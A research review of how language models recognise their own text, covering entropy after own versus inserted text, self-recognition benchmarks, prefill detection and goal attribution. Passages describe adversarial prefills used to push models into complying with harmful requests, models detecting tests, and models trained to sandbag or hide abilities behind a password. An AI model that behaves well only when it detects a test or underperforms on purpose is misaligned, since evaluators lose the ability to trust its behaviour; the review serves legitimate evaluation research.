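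A negative intercept might reflect a state the model enters when acting as the Assistant. But G. and Lindsey took the chat measurements at the start of a reply. The first word of a reply often determines what kind of sentence follows, which could lower entropy regardless of who chose the word. Repeating the test in the middle of replies, and on another model's replies placed in the Assistant's turn, would show how much of the intercept depends on position.

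Steering supports the claim that surprise affects entropy. G. and Lindsey grouped the model's activations by how surprising the latest word had been, then pushed new activations towards one group or another in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers. Pushing towards high surprise raised output entropy, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. General damage to the network is unlikely to explain changes in both directions.

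When they instead steered along the model's representation of its own entropy, with targets from 0 to 0.93 nats, the output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. This push covered fewer layers but was three times as strong relative to the distance between groups. The two tests are therefore not perfectly matched, though the contrast between their results is still large.

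The directions that encode surprise and entropy also change when the model writes as the Assistant. In layer 21, most of the post-trained model's directions for web text were similar to the base model's. For text it generated in chat, they no longer aligned, although the activations mostly kept the same arrangement relative to one another. The change may reflect a distinct internal state for the model's own output, or it may come from the chat formatting alone, which the web text lacked. Another model's answer with the same formatting would help separate these explanations, but the comparison did not include one.

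### Committing to a topic

A post-trained model is also less uncertain than its base model about the overall topic of its reply. G. and Lindsey wrote eight open prompts, such as one asking the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each from the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B. On all eight prompts, the post-trained model wrote about fewer topics, and its most common topic made up a larger share of its replies.

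They conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before writing its first word. The samples alone show only that the topic is highly predictable from the prompt. A model could produce the same narrow range of topics by making one confident prediction after another, without storing a plan. Their work on whether the model can report that someone else wrote its opening provides further evidence for a stored intention.

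They then tested what happens when the reply starts on a different topic. They paired each open prompt with a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They took the first few words of the model's reply to the specific prompt ("Haggis is") and used them as a prefill, which is text placed in the model's turn as if the model had written it. The prefill followed the specific prompt in one condition and the open prompt in the other. They measured entropy from the 6th to the 300th token of the reply.

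In the post-trained model, entropy was higher after the open prompt in every domain. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the plotted results, their caption and the section's title all match the direction reported here. The pattern reversed in the base model, presumably because it had no strong preference and the prefill narrowed an otherwise open question.

The result depended on whether the prefilled words fitted the prompt the model was now answering. An unfamiliar style can't explain it, because the model had written those words itself. But the two prompts also differ in other ways, and the base model is an imperfect control for those differences. A better-controlled test would keep the open prompt and compare prefills on the model's favourite topic with prefills on topics it rarely chooses.

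### Familiarity or self-recognition

A transformer's activations depend only on its weights and its input. After the same prompt, the words "Haggis is" produce the same activations whether the model sampled them or an experimenter typed them. So a model cannot detect who wrote a text from the words alone. At most, it can detect that it would probably have written similar text.

A language model has no equivalent of the brain's copy of each motor command, but its activations carry information about what it predicted. This information is a useful substitute when the model strongly favours a few options. Suppose a post-trained model would choose pizza 90% of the time when asked for a food, and another author would choose it 10% of the time. Finding "pizza" in the reply multiplies the odds that the model wrote the reply by nine. For a base model that would choose pizza 12% of the time, the same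 word multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Post-training can therefore make a model's own text easier to recognise by making the model more predictable.

Low entropy alone is a poor sign of authorship, since well-known text also produces it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has very low entropy when it reads memorised passages such as the Declaration of Independence, yet readily identifies them as text it did not write.

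Text from the same network can also be surprising. G. asked the model to answer as a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant when asked what it thinks about when it looks at the stars. G. then measured the model's surprise at each answer under the original instructions and under a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant. Average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times higher under the plain instruction, but the difference had narrowed considerably by the 80th token.

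The same weights produced every word, so what counts as the model's own text depends on the character it is playing. In line with this, G. and Lindsey found the own-text effect strongest for the default Assistant. The effect also narrows as the model quickly adapts to an unexpected voice, so measurements taken early in a passage could show a much larger effect than later ones.

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment in which five models read one another's answers. Yang and colleagues ran the closest independent test, replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random ones. In both base and post-trained models, entropy jumped, then fell as the model continued writing, so the reaction doesn't depend on post-training. But the random tokens were nonsense as well as not the model's own, and a coherent passage by another author might have had a much smaller effect.

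Another of their experiments shows that words from another model can make a base model's output more predictable. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each reply, but whenever its most likely next word had a low probability, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these insertions came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor dropped substantially. Yang and colleagues think that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings, such as "Sure", that already lead to predictable text.

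A model can have a genuine reaction to its own words and still be self-deluded. In the prize game, the deluded model's entropy about the contents of its box wrongly falls from 0.69 to zero, whereas it would stay at 0.69 if the model correctly treated the choice as its own. Researchers therefore cannot tell from lower entropy after a model's own output whether the model is deluded. To find out, they would have to measure its confidence about facts that the output could not have revealed, such as details that depend on a birth date it has just guessed.

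Researchers could separate familiarity from recognition more directly by comparing places in a model's own answers with places in other answers where the preceding words were equally surprising to the model. They would also have to match the questions and the positions in the reply. If the model's reactions to the two kinds of text no longer differed, surprise would account for the original gap. If some of the gap remained, as G. and Lindsey's account suggests it should, researchers could look for what else in the text the model was responding to.

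### Agents that read their own and others' text

G. and Lindsey tested simple prompts, and they point out that agents' situation is different because their own words alternate with tool outputs, documents and files. Researchers have measured entropy in such agent runs, but for other purposes.

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens an agent writes after each tool result, and rises more after web searches than after the output of a Python program. They attribute this to the difference between outside text and the model's own reasoning, which fits the own-text effect. But the new information in a tool result and the new decision it requires could also raise entropy, and search results usually contain more information than a program's numeric output.

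The change in an agent's entropy after a tool call also depends on whether the result is useful. In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each tool call as good or poor, then compared the average entropy of the agent's reasoning before and after the result. The table gives the change in nats, averaged over three kinds of task.

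| Fine-tuned model | After good calls | After poor calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.025 | +0.019 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.024 | +0.011 |

For Qwen, entropy fell after good tool calls and rose after poor ones in every kind of task. Llama had two small exceptions, a slight rise after good search calls and a slight fall after poor calls in mathematics. The model wrote none of the tool results, so their source can't explain why entropy fell after some and rose after others. These findings may still be compatible with the rise Dong and colleagues measured, because Li and colleagues averaged over the whole passage of reasoning, which could hide a brief rise before a longer fall.

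Yang and colleagues controlled the content more tightly. They gave models a task, a partial plan and one message from the environment. In one scenario, a warehouse robot is carrying a fragile package down a corridor, and the message is a normal progress report, a warning that a cart is blocking the way, or a string of random characters. The warning and the random characters both raised the branching factor compared with the progress report, though only slightly in the most heavily post-trained models. Because all three messages came from the environment, the models were reacting to what was unexpected in the messages rather than to their source.

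Patterns over longer runs also depend on the software that connects the model to its tools. *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B-IT with two such programs on the same benchmark. With OpenClaw, average entropy was highest in runs with a single tool call and lower in runs with more. With OpenCode, among runs that ended in a wrong answer, average entropy was highest at about four calls. A trend found with one program may therefore be weak evidence of how the model reacts to its own text in general.

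Other experiments change who wrote the agent's earlier steps and measure how well it performs. *The Handoff Tax*, a 2026 study of coding agents that take over a task partway through, finds that the value of the earlier model's record depends on whether a stronger or a weaker model takes over. It reports that a stronger model taking over from a weaker one achieved a better balance of cost and quality when it received less of the weaker model's record.

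*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) studied agents that work over several sessions, and compared their performance when given another model's history with their performance when given their own. Weaker models generally did better with a stronger model's history than with their own. Stronger models did worse with a weaker model's history, even when the earlier sessions had been equally correct. The agents seem to pick up good or bad ways of working from whatever history they receive. If foreign text harmed an agent simply because it was foreign, the weaker models should have done worse too.

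To isolate a reaction to authorship in a long run, researchers would have to reword the agent's earlier steps without changing any action or result. Another model could reword half of those steps in one version of the run, and the agent could reword the same steps in a second version, so that both contained rewritten text. If the agent's later entropy differed between the two versions after matching for surprise, better information or a better plan could not easily explain the difference.

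## How models judge whether they wrote something

A model can become more confident after reading its own words and still answer wrongly when asked whether it wrote them. Researchers have asked language models this question in many forms, and scores range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. Much of this variation comes from the tests, which often let a model succeed, or make it fail, for reasons unrelated to authorship.

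### Early tests and the "self" vector

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that three groups reported in 2024 of whether models recognise their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from human writing, whether it read one text at a time or chose between two. Laine and colleagues found that several models could pick their own text over a person's more often than chance. Davidson and colleagues used a multiple-choice test and concluded that the models mostly picked the answer they thought was best, whoever had written it.

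Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct could pick out its own text when it was paired with a comparable model's, though it did worse once they equalised the lengths. They also found a direction in the model's activations, the "self" vector, that controls its answers. Steering the model one way along this direction makes it answer that it wrote a text, and steering it the other way makes it answer that it didn't. G. and Lindsey note that the model's claims of authorship had little to do with how predictable each text was to it.

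The "self" vector is good evidence that the model's answer depends on a particular internal state, but it doesn't show what puts the model in that state. Steering would have the same effect whether the model normally answered by recognising its own style, judging quality or guessing.

### Ten models, two tasks

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500. Each model had written a tenth of each set. In one task, a model read a text and answered yes or no to whether it was the author. In the other, it chose the author from a list of all ten models.

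| Task | Average accuracy | Accuracy without any recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, 100-word texts | 82.1% | 90% (always answering "no") |
| Yes or no, 500-word texts | 72.3% | 90% (always answering "no") |
| Choosing among ten authors | 10–11% | 10% |

The models did so badly at choosing the author partly because they nearly always gave the same few names. On the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although those models had written only 40% of them. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right only about its own texts. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that GPT-5 could not be the author because it had not been released yet.

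The yes-or-no scores are harder to interpret, because a model can fall below 90% and still have some ability to recognise its text. Suppose it claims half of its own texts and a quarter of the others. Its accuracy is then

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725

which is close to the real average on the longer texts, even though this model claims its own texts twice as often as other models' texts. Bai and colleagues also report a measure that balances missed texts against false claims, and no model did well on it. Their results show that the models' answers are unreliable, but leave open whether the models have some information about authorship that a reluctance or an eagerness to claim texts obscures.

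*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a task from Laine's group. The model continues a short passage, and the researchers pair its continuation with the human original, labelling the two writers Entity 1 and Entity 2. Some questions ask the model which entity it is. Others present a new pair of texts and ask which entity wrote each one. Guessing would score 50%, and three people who tried the task in a pilot got everything right. Of 18 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50% on all 15 abilities in the benchmark, which include self-recognition. The ability on which another model did not score above 50% may not have been self-recognition.

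Even a high score on this task would be limited evidence of self-recognition. The other writer is always human, so a model that could recognise AI writing in general would do well. A model could also match the new texts to the two entities by comparing styles, without identifying which entity it was.

### Why the tests disagree

St. Amand and colleagues tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and computer code. They showed each model either one text or a pair, and placed the texts either in a user's message or in the assistant's earlier turns. In the single-text tests, they gave equal weight to the model's own texts and other models' texts so that a model could not score well by always giving the same answer.

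Accuracy was typically higher with pairs than with single texts. A pair forces the model to choose one text as its own, so a general tendency to deny authorship can't lower its score. The model can also compare the two texts. Accuracy was also higher when the texts were in a user's message than when they were in the assistant's turns. The conversation format presents everything in the assistant's turns as the model's own, which may explain the difference.

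Text quality had a large effect in all these conditions. St. Amand and colleagues found that judges did very well against much weaker writers and fell below chance against stronger ones, with strength rated from people's votes between models' answers. A model with no information about authorship should score about 50% against any opponent. A model that claims the better text as its own would score above 50% when its text is usually better and below 50% when it usually isn't.

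The researchers also asked the models which text in each pair was better. Across models, the rate at which they preferred their own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how accurately they recognised it, depending on the type of writing. When the pairs appeared in a user's message, 21 of 23 judges were still estimated to be more accurate than chance when judge and writer had equal ratings. For 17 of them, sampling error is unlikely to explain the margin. With single texts in the assistant's turns, the estimates were all within five percentage points of chance.

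The remaining accuracy at equal ratings could reflect genuine recognition, or models could prefer their own way of writing and claim the text they prefer. Training experiments suggest that recognition can also influence preference. When St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text, the models chose that text as the better of a pair more often, by a median of 25 percentage points. A correlation between preference and recognition therefore doesn't show that models judge authorship by quality alone.

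Predictability isn't a dependable cue either. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that human-written news summaries were generally more predictable to Ministral-3-8B-Instruct than its own, so the model would often have been wrong if it had claimed the more predictable text. The same paper describes classifiers that identify a model's own text from its activations. Such classifiers can show that the activations contain information about the author, but the model may not use it when asked who wrote the text.

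### Twenty-three judges, twenty-two writers

In G.'s work on surprise, a single model played both the pirate and the noir detective. G. also used such characters to study whose writing a model recognises as "its own". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. Then, either as one of these characters or as the default Assistant, it judged who had written the summaries, answering "Me" or "Someone else". The table shows the average probability it gave to "Me" when judging as the Assistant.

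| Source of the text | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|
| The Assistant | 0.85–0.88 |
| The librarian | 0.89 |
| The pirate | 0.05 |
| People, including famous passages | Near zero |

The model attributed the pirate's summaries to someone else, although its own weights had produced them. It also attributed summaries by the base version of Llama, a different network, to itself about as confidently as it did its own. Its answers therefore corresponded more closely to whether the text was the kind the Assistant would write than to which network had written it.

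The model also classified famous passages as not its own, although it predicts them easily. G. found that the model is good at identifying well-known human authors from short extracts, and that it seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms to recognise its own text. It may therefore reject a famous passage because it recognises the real author.

When the model judged as one of the 22 characters, it gave an average probability of 0.78 that it had written that character's text. Each character claimed its own text at least as readily as any other judge did, but many also claimed texts by others. Characters close to the Assistant, such as the professor and the librarian, tended to claim one another's texts, and the more theatrical characters did the same among themselves.

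These claims were often one-sided. The pirate gave a 0.97 probability that it had written the dragon's summaries, while the dragon gave only a 0.30 probability that it had written the pirate's. If each character claimed texts according to how closely their style resembled its own, the two figures should be similar, because the resemblance between two styles is the same in both directions.

### Comparing a text with what the Assistant would write

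G. suggests that a distinctive character judges a text by comparing two explanations, that the character wrote it or that the Assistant did. In statistics, the standard way to compare two explanations is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. For a judge e, its logarithm is

log p(text | e wrote it) − log p(text | the Assistant wrote it)

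A positive value favours "Me". If a summary has 20 words and each word is on average 0.5 nats less surprising under the pirate's predictions than under the Assistant's, the logarithm is 10, which makes the text about 22,000 times as probable under the pirate as under the Assistant.

This comparison could explain why the pirate claims the dragon's summaries. The pirate may predict them much better than the Assistant does, and the comparison leaves out the dragon. The comparison could also explain why the results are one-sided, because the dragon may predict the pirate's text little or no better than the Assistant does.

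To test this, G. measured the model's uncertainty as it read each summary in the role of each judge. For the distinctive judges, the best predictor of whether they claimed to have written a summary was how much less uncertain the model was as that judge than as the Assistant. Comparing the judge with the actual writer predicted these claims less well. G. then tried each of the other characters as the baseline instead of the Assistant. Of the 23 candidates, the Assistant was among the three best baselines for seven of the eight most distinctive judges.

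The same comparison did not work for judges who resembled the Assistant, ranking between 15th and 22nd. G. also found no fixed standard against which the Assistant judges texts. The Assistant's claims to have written a text depended instead on how different the writer was from it, measured either by comparing the two characters' activations or by how much more uncertain the Assistant was than the writer about the writer's text.

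All of this evidence for the likelihood-ratio account is correlational, and G. says that the paper doesn't test the proposed mechanism directly. G.'s main measure, entropy, is also only a substitute for how surprising the words were, which is what a likelihood ratio depends on. When a confident prediction is wrong, entropy is low but surprise is high. G.'s method for choosing between predictors also worked on judges left out of the fitting, but it reduced the typical error by only 22% compared with always predicting the average claim.

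G. ran a steering experiment on the same model, using 20 of its own summaries and 20 written by people. Without steering, the model gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 on its own summaries and 0.16 on the human ones. Pushing the activations at every word along a direction related to uncertainty could raise both figures to about 0.99 or lower both to about 0.05. At either extreme, the model no longer distinguished the two sets, so strong steering changed how likely it was to answer "Me" for any text without improving its judgement of who wrote it.

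The location of the steering also mattered. Steering only the words before the summary raised the probability of the model claiming a human-written summary as its own to 0.71, while steering only the summary never made it claim one. The model's judgement therefore depends heavily on activity outside the text it is judging. This fits with the model setting up a standard of comparison in advance, but also with it entering a state in which it claims almost any text.

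### Detecting inserted words

Most authorship tests show the model a text outside the conversation where it was written. Prefill tests instead alter the model's own side of a conversation and check whether it notices. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings, so that they knew what it would normally choose.

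The researchers then inserted text arguing for one of the options in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked it whether any of its side of the conversation had come from elsewhere. They also recorded whether the model went along with the inserted preference or moved away from it, which they call resistance.

When it had to answer without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged an unaltered conversation. Averaging its accuracy on altered and unaltered conversations gives about 55% to 68%, where chance is 50%. Under the most favourable prompting, it flagged 95% of insertions in its reasoning, so the low figures partly reflect how the researchers prompted it.

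Noticing an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. The table gives the share of cases in which Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Location of the inserted text | Flagged but went along with it | Resisted but did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Resistance to inserted reasoning is weak evidence that a model knows which words are its own. After an argument for blockbusters is inserted, a model may return to independent games just because it still prefers them, without recognising that someone else wrote the argument. Consistent with this, every model resisted much more when the insertion opposed its preference. Having a different model reword the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it, but had little consistent effect on resistance.

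In more realistic records, models also relied on cues not necessarily connected to authorship. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim long programming sessions as their own if the sessions had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the sessions, including most of its own successful ones. In another case, the testing software had left hidden tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them changed how often models disowned the messages.

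Wang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by replacing single turns in fixed conversations, so that every model judged the same material. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80. But when the researchers simply asked models to continue the conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked that a turn was not theirs, and they rarely did so.

Models can also say they intended text that was inserted into their replies. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested ten open-weight models by inserting openings into their replies to make them comply with harmful requests. When the insertion changed whether a model refused, the models later said they had intended the reply 25.3% of the time on average. When the insertion led to an unsafe reply, the rate ranged from 5.5% to 75.2% across models.

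### Checking words against an intention

A model asked whether it meant to write something could reread the conversation and estimate what it would have written. It could also use activity left over from before the words appeared, when it was already preparing a reply. Lindsey designed an experiment to detect this second method, which would be a form of introspection.

Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then replaced the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually called it an accident. Lindsey repeated the test while adding the activation pattern for the inserted word to the model's processing of the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

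A general disturbance is unlikely to explain the effect, because adding the pattern for a different word did not produce it, and neither did adding the matching pattern after the inserted word had appeared. The model's judgement evidently depends on whether something related to the word was active beforehand. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in several other Claude models.

However, the added pattern may have made the sentence seem related to bread, rather than acting as a false memory of an intention. "Bread" would then have seemed a sensible reply when the model later reconsidered it. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, which guards against the pattern overwriting the text. But a model could copy a sentence perfectly and still have a distorted impression of what it was about. Lindsey accepts that a range of possibilities exists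 between recalling an intention and working out the answer again.

G. and Lindsey used the paired prompts from their work on topics, one asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of any food and the other asking it to describe haggis. The model answered and then reported whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. As a transformer processes text, it stores numbers for each word, called keys and values, and uses them to process later words. The researchers replaced the stored numbers for the user's request with those from the paired request, a form of activation patching.

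They patched in both directions. In the first, the model freely chose a food, and the patch replaced its stored request with the one about haggis. The model then wrongly reported a prefill. The researchers could produce this error in all eight subject areas they tried, though the best moment to apply the patch varied. In the second, they inserted "Haggis is" after the open request and then patched in the request about haggis. They ran this version in the five areas where short insertions reliably triggered detection. Before the patch, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After it, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

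The patch worked even when the researchers applied it after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed the answer. The model therefore makes the comparison when it reports, rather than repeating a judgment it made while writing. This fits the researchers' earlier finding that the report doesn't depend on the surprise mechanism.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic with the user's words and compares the answer with that topic. But the patch also replaces the request itself. If the stored request is to describe haggis, an answer about haggis fits it and an answer about pizza doesn't. A model that only checked whether the answer fit the request would produce both patching results.

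The results before patching are harder to explain in that way. "Haggis is" begins a good answer to a request for any food, yet the model usually recognised it as inserted. The model must have had some expectation of which food it would choose, whether it had stored this or worked it out afterwards. Researchers could separate an intention from the request by patching between two conversations that end with the same open request but whose earlier remarks lead the model to favour different foods.

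### Recognition and knowing that one acted

A model can recognise its own style in a text without knowing that it wrote the text. A good imitation has the same style, and Llama's judgements of its base version's summaries show that a different network's text can pass as its own. Recognising a style is like recognising one's own handwriting, which can be reliable when nobody else writes the same way but gives no information about the occasion on which someone wrote the words.

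A character's identity is in one respect a better guide than wording alone, because it links the text to what a particular speaker would choose. A model that always speaks as the Assistant can usually tell what it wrote by recognising the Assistant. But this fails when the model changes character. Llama denied writing the pirate's summaries when judging as the Assistant, and claimed the dragon's when judging as the pirate. These answers may be reasonable if "you" means the character, but they are wrong about which system wrote the text.

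Checking an intention comes closest, because it concerns what the model was about to do on a particular occasion. The check can still miss insertions that match what the model would have chosen. In three of the four models whose detection beat chance, Wang and colleagues found that insertions agreeing with the model's preference were significantly less likely to raise suspicion than opposing ones. The check can also reject the model's own words when the model produces something it had given a low probability. If a model would choose haggis once in a hundred replies, a check that expects something else will treat that genuine reply as an insertion. G. found that Llama stopped claiming its own summaries when the sampling settings made its word choices very erratic.

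These errors are possible because a language model receives no separate signal marking the words it generated. The nearest substitute is the conversation format, which labels some messages as the assistant's.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested how 25 open-weight models use the label that marks a message as the assistant's, the user's or the system's. They placed identical text under each label, so that only the label differed. In 13 models, the activations for the assistant's version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of these models could correctly report which messages were their own, but none of the other 12 could. The researchers then edited the activity associated with the label in six of the seven, and the models stopped identifying assistant messages as their own. The reverse edit made them more likely to identify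 a user's message as their own.

A model that relies on the label is normally right, because the software attaches that label to whatever the model writes. But the software attaches the same label to a prefill, which the model didn't write. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the models need not have written the text, so a correct answer showed only that they had read the label. Style and intention are useful because they can reveal when the label is wrong.

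A model that correctly identifies text as its own may still treat it as independent evidence. For example, it might guess someone's date of birth, correctly report that it wrote the date, and still rely on it as if a biographer had looked it up. None of these studies tested for this error. Researchers could ask a model who wrote the date, then measure how strongly it relies on that date in later answers. If it relied as much on a date it identified as its own guess as on one from a trustworthy source, identifying the author correctly would not be preventing self-delusion.

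## What this means for situational awareness and for attributing goals

Researchers call a model's knowledge of its own circumstances situational awareness. They study it largely because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test. A model has only part of this knowledge if it correctly reports that it wrote a sentence but then relies on the sentence as if someone had looked up the facts.

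### Knowing what one is and knowing what one has done

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) sets three conditions for situational awareness. The model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it. It must be able to recognise which of these stages it is in. And this knowledge must be self-locating, meaning that the model connects it to itself. In the paper's example, Brad Pitt has total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He now knows this fact, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

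In 2024, Laine and colleagues built a benchmark around a similar idea, with over 13,000 questions in seven categories. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) summarises the shared definition as knowing facts about oneself, drawing conclusions about one's situation and acting on them.

The most important thing for a sequence model to know when it acts is that a particular output is its own act and will return as its input. Neither definition states this explicitly. A model that answered every question with one word and then stopped could meet all three of Berglund and colleagues' conditions without ever reading its own output. G. and Lindsey describe recognising one's own output as part of situational awareness.

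A model can know facts about being an AI without knowing which words in its input it produced itself. In an example of self-delusion from Douglas and colleagues, a model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper and then treats the name as established. The same model might be able to explain that it is a language model, that it writes one word at a time, and that each word becomes part of its input. It couldn't tell from those facts whether "Maxwell" came from the paper's title page or from a guess.

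Berglund and colleagues' own experiments show that a model trained on a description of a behaviour may not produce that behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, without any examples of the chatbots' answers. They then asked the model to respond as each chatbot. When the training text only repeated the same descriptions, the model almost never behaved as described. It began to succeed when they added paraphrases, up to 300 for each description.

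So facts can shape behaviour after the right training, and documents about how a model's outputs return as its inputs might help it discount its own guesses. But the model could tell when the description applied because the prompt named Pangolin, and no similar cue marks a guess.

Recognising its own text also tells a model little about whether developers are testing or training it, because the model writes its own turns in most tests, in real use and in reinforcement learning. Suppose half of all conversations are tests, and someone has inserted words into the model's turn in 5% of the tests and 1% of the real conversations. Then

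P(test | only its own words) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) = 0.49

P(test | inserted words) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) = 0.83

These rates are invented, but they illustrate why someone else's words can be a clue when the model's own words are not. G. and Lindsey warn evaluators that a model reacts to inserted words, so its behaviour after a prefill may differ from its behaviour without one.

A model can also recognise a test without recognising its own text, for instance because the question resembles a published benchmark. *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey, divides the evaluation of situational awareness into recognising the stage, detecting risks in the environment and adapting decisions to the situation. It does not include recognising one's own output. AwarenessBench, by Li and colleagues, tests the two abilities separately, under different headings. The median model did better than the human groups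 only at judging the stage. Most models were well behind people in self-awareness, the heading that includes recognising one's own text.

### Three possible owners of a goal

When a sequence model's behaviour seems to pursue a goal, the goal might belong to the demonstrator, who was pursuing it in the recorded behaviour. It might belong to the character the model is producing, such as a chess player rated 1100 or the Assistant, who need not match any one recorded person. Or it might belong to the deployed policy, the rule the running system follows no matter which character it produces. The attribution matters because each one implies different behaviour from the system when circumstances change.

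Suppose someone plays against the chess network Maia-2 and sets its rating to 1100. A bishop on the far side of the board attacks the network's queen, but the network moves a pawn and loses the queen. One observer concludes that the network wants to lose, while another concludes that it is predicting a weak player who wants to win and has overlooked the bishop.

Both explanations fit this move, but they make different predictions about others.

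| Test | The policy aims to lose | It predicts a weak player who wants to win |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, rating raised to 2000 | Loses the queen again | Saves the queen |
| Rating 1100, with an easy checkmate available | Avoids the checkmate | Often plays it |
| Rating 1100, with an obvious attack on the queen | Leaves the queen where it is | Usually moves it |
| Rating 1100, over many positions | Blunders more than real players at that rating | Blunders about as often as they do |

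Changing the rating is the simplest test, because the board and the network's weights stay the same. In the positions that *Playing Dumb* collected, raising the rating makes Maia-2 play the best move instead of a blunder. This rules out a policy that always aims to lose, but not one that aims to lose whenever the rating is low. The other tests therefore keep the rating at 1100. At that rating, a policy that aims to lose would give its queen away even where real novices would keep it.

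Probing Maia-2 for chess knowledge would not settle whether it aims to play badly. Its activations at low ratings contain enough information to find much better moves, but so would those of a network that was losing on purpose. *Playing Dumb* cites research on language models that people have prompted or fine-tuned to underperform on tests, or to hide abilities behind a password. Those models may be better described as aiming to do badly.

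Maia-2's training supports interpreting its character as a weak player who wants to win. Training rewarded the network for matching people's moves, and most people who play rated chess are presumably trying to win. The goal of winning belongs to the people it imitates and, in a derived sense, to the character. The deployed policy seems to pursue neither winning nor losing.

It would also be a mistake to say that the policy has the goal of predicting accurately. A policy with that goal would steer the game towards positions where human moves are easy to predict, perhaps by exchanging pieces until few legal moves remained. Training didn't reward this, because the network's predictions never affected which position came next.

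### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of reasoning into a general test by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock can block a pipe perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't trying to stop the water.

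In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances are

P(cheese | go right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | go left) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

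If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that is trying to reach the cheese should then head left, away from where the cheese usually is. One that kept going right would be following a habit. The test is fair only if the mouse can learn about the change, for instance through repeated trials.

How a system adapts can also reveal what it has learned about the world. In simulations, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) recovered the causal structure of a small medical problem from how a doctor's treatment policy changed when the researchers altered the patients' diseases. The method worked well even when the doctor adapted imperfectly.

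We can apply the criterion to the lost queen by supposing that a chess server introduces a rule that the first player to lose a queen wins. A human demonstrator who hears about the rule will start offering the queen, and so passes the test. Maia-2 has no input for the rules, so the frozen model will play exactly as before at every rating, and by this criterion it is not an agent.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but that designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. They therefore count reinforcement learning as an agent when its training process is included, but the frozen policy it produces is generally not one.

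Training on outcomes adapts a model to the effects of its own actions, but pure imitation does not. If people took up the queen rule and researchers trained a new Maia on their games, the new network would give up its queen too, but only because it copied people who had adapted to the rule. To test whether the training process itself adapts, the researchers would have to keep the recordings the same and change only what the network's own moves do. Training on recordings of ordinary chess would produce the same network whatever rule its server used, while training on the network's wins and losses on a server with the queen rule would teach it to offer its queen.

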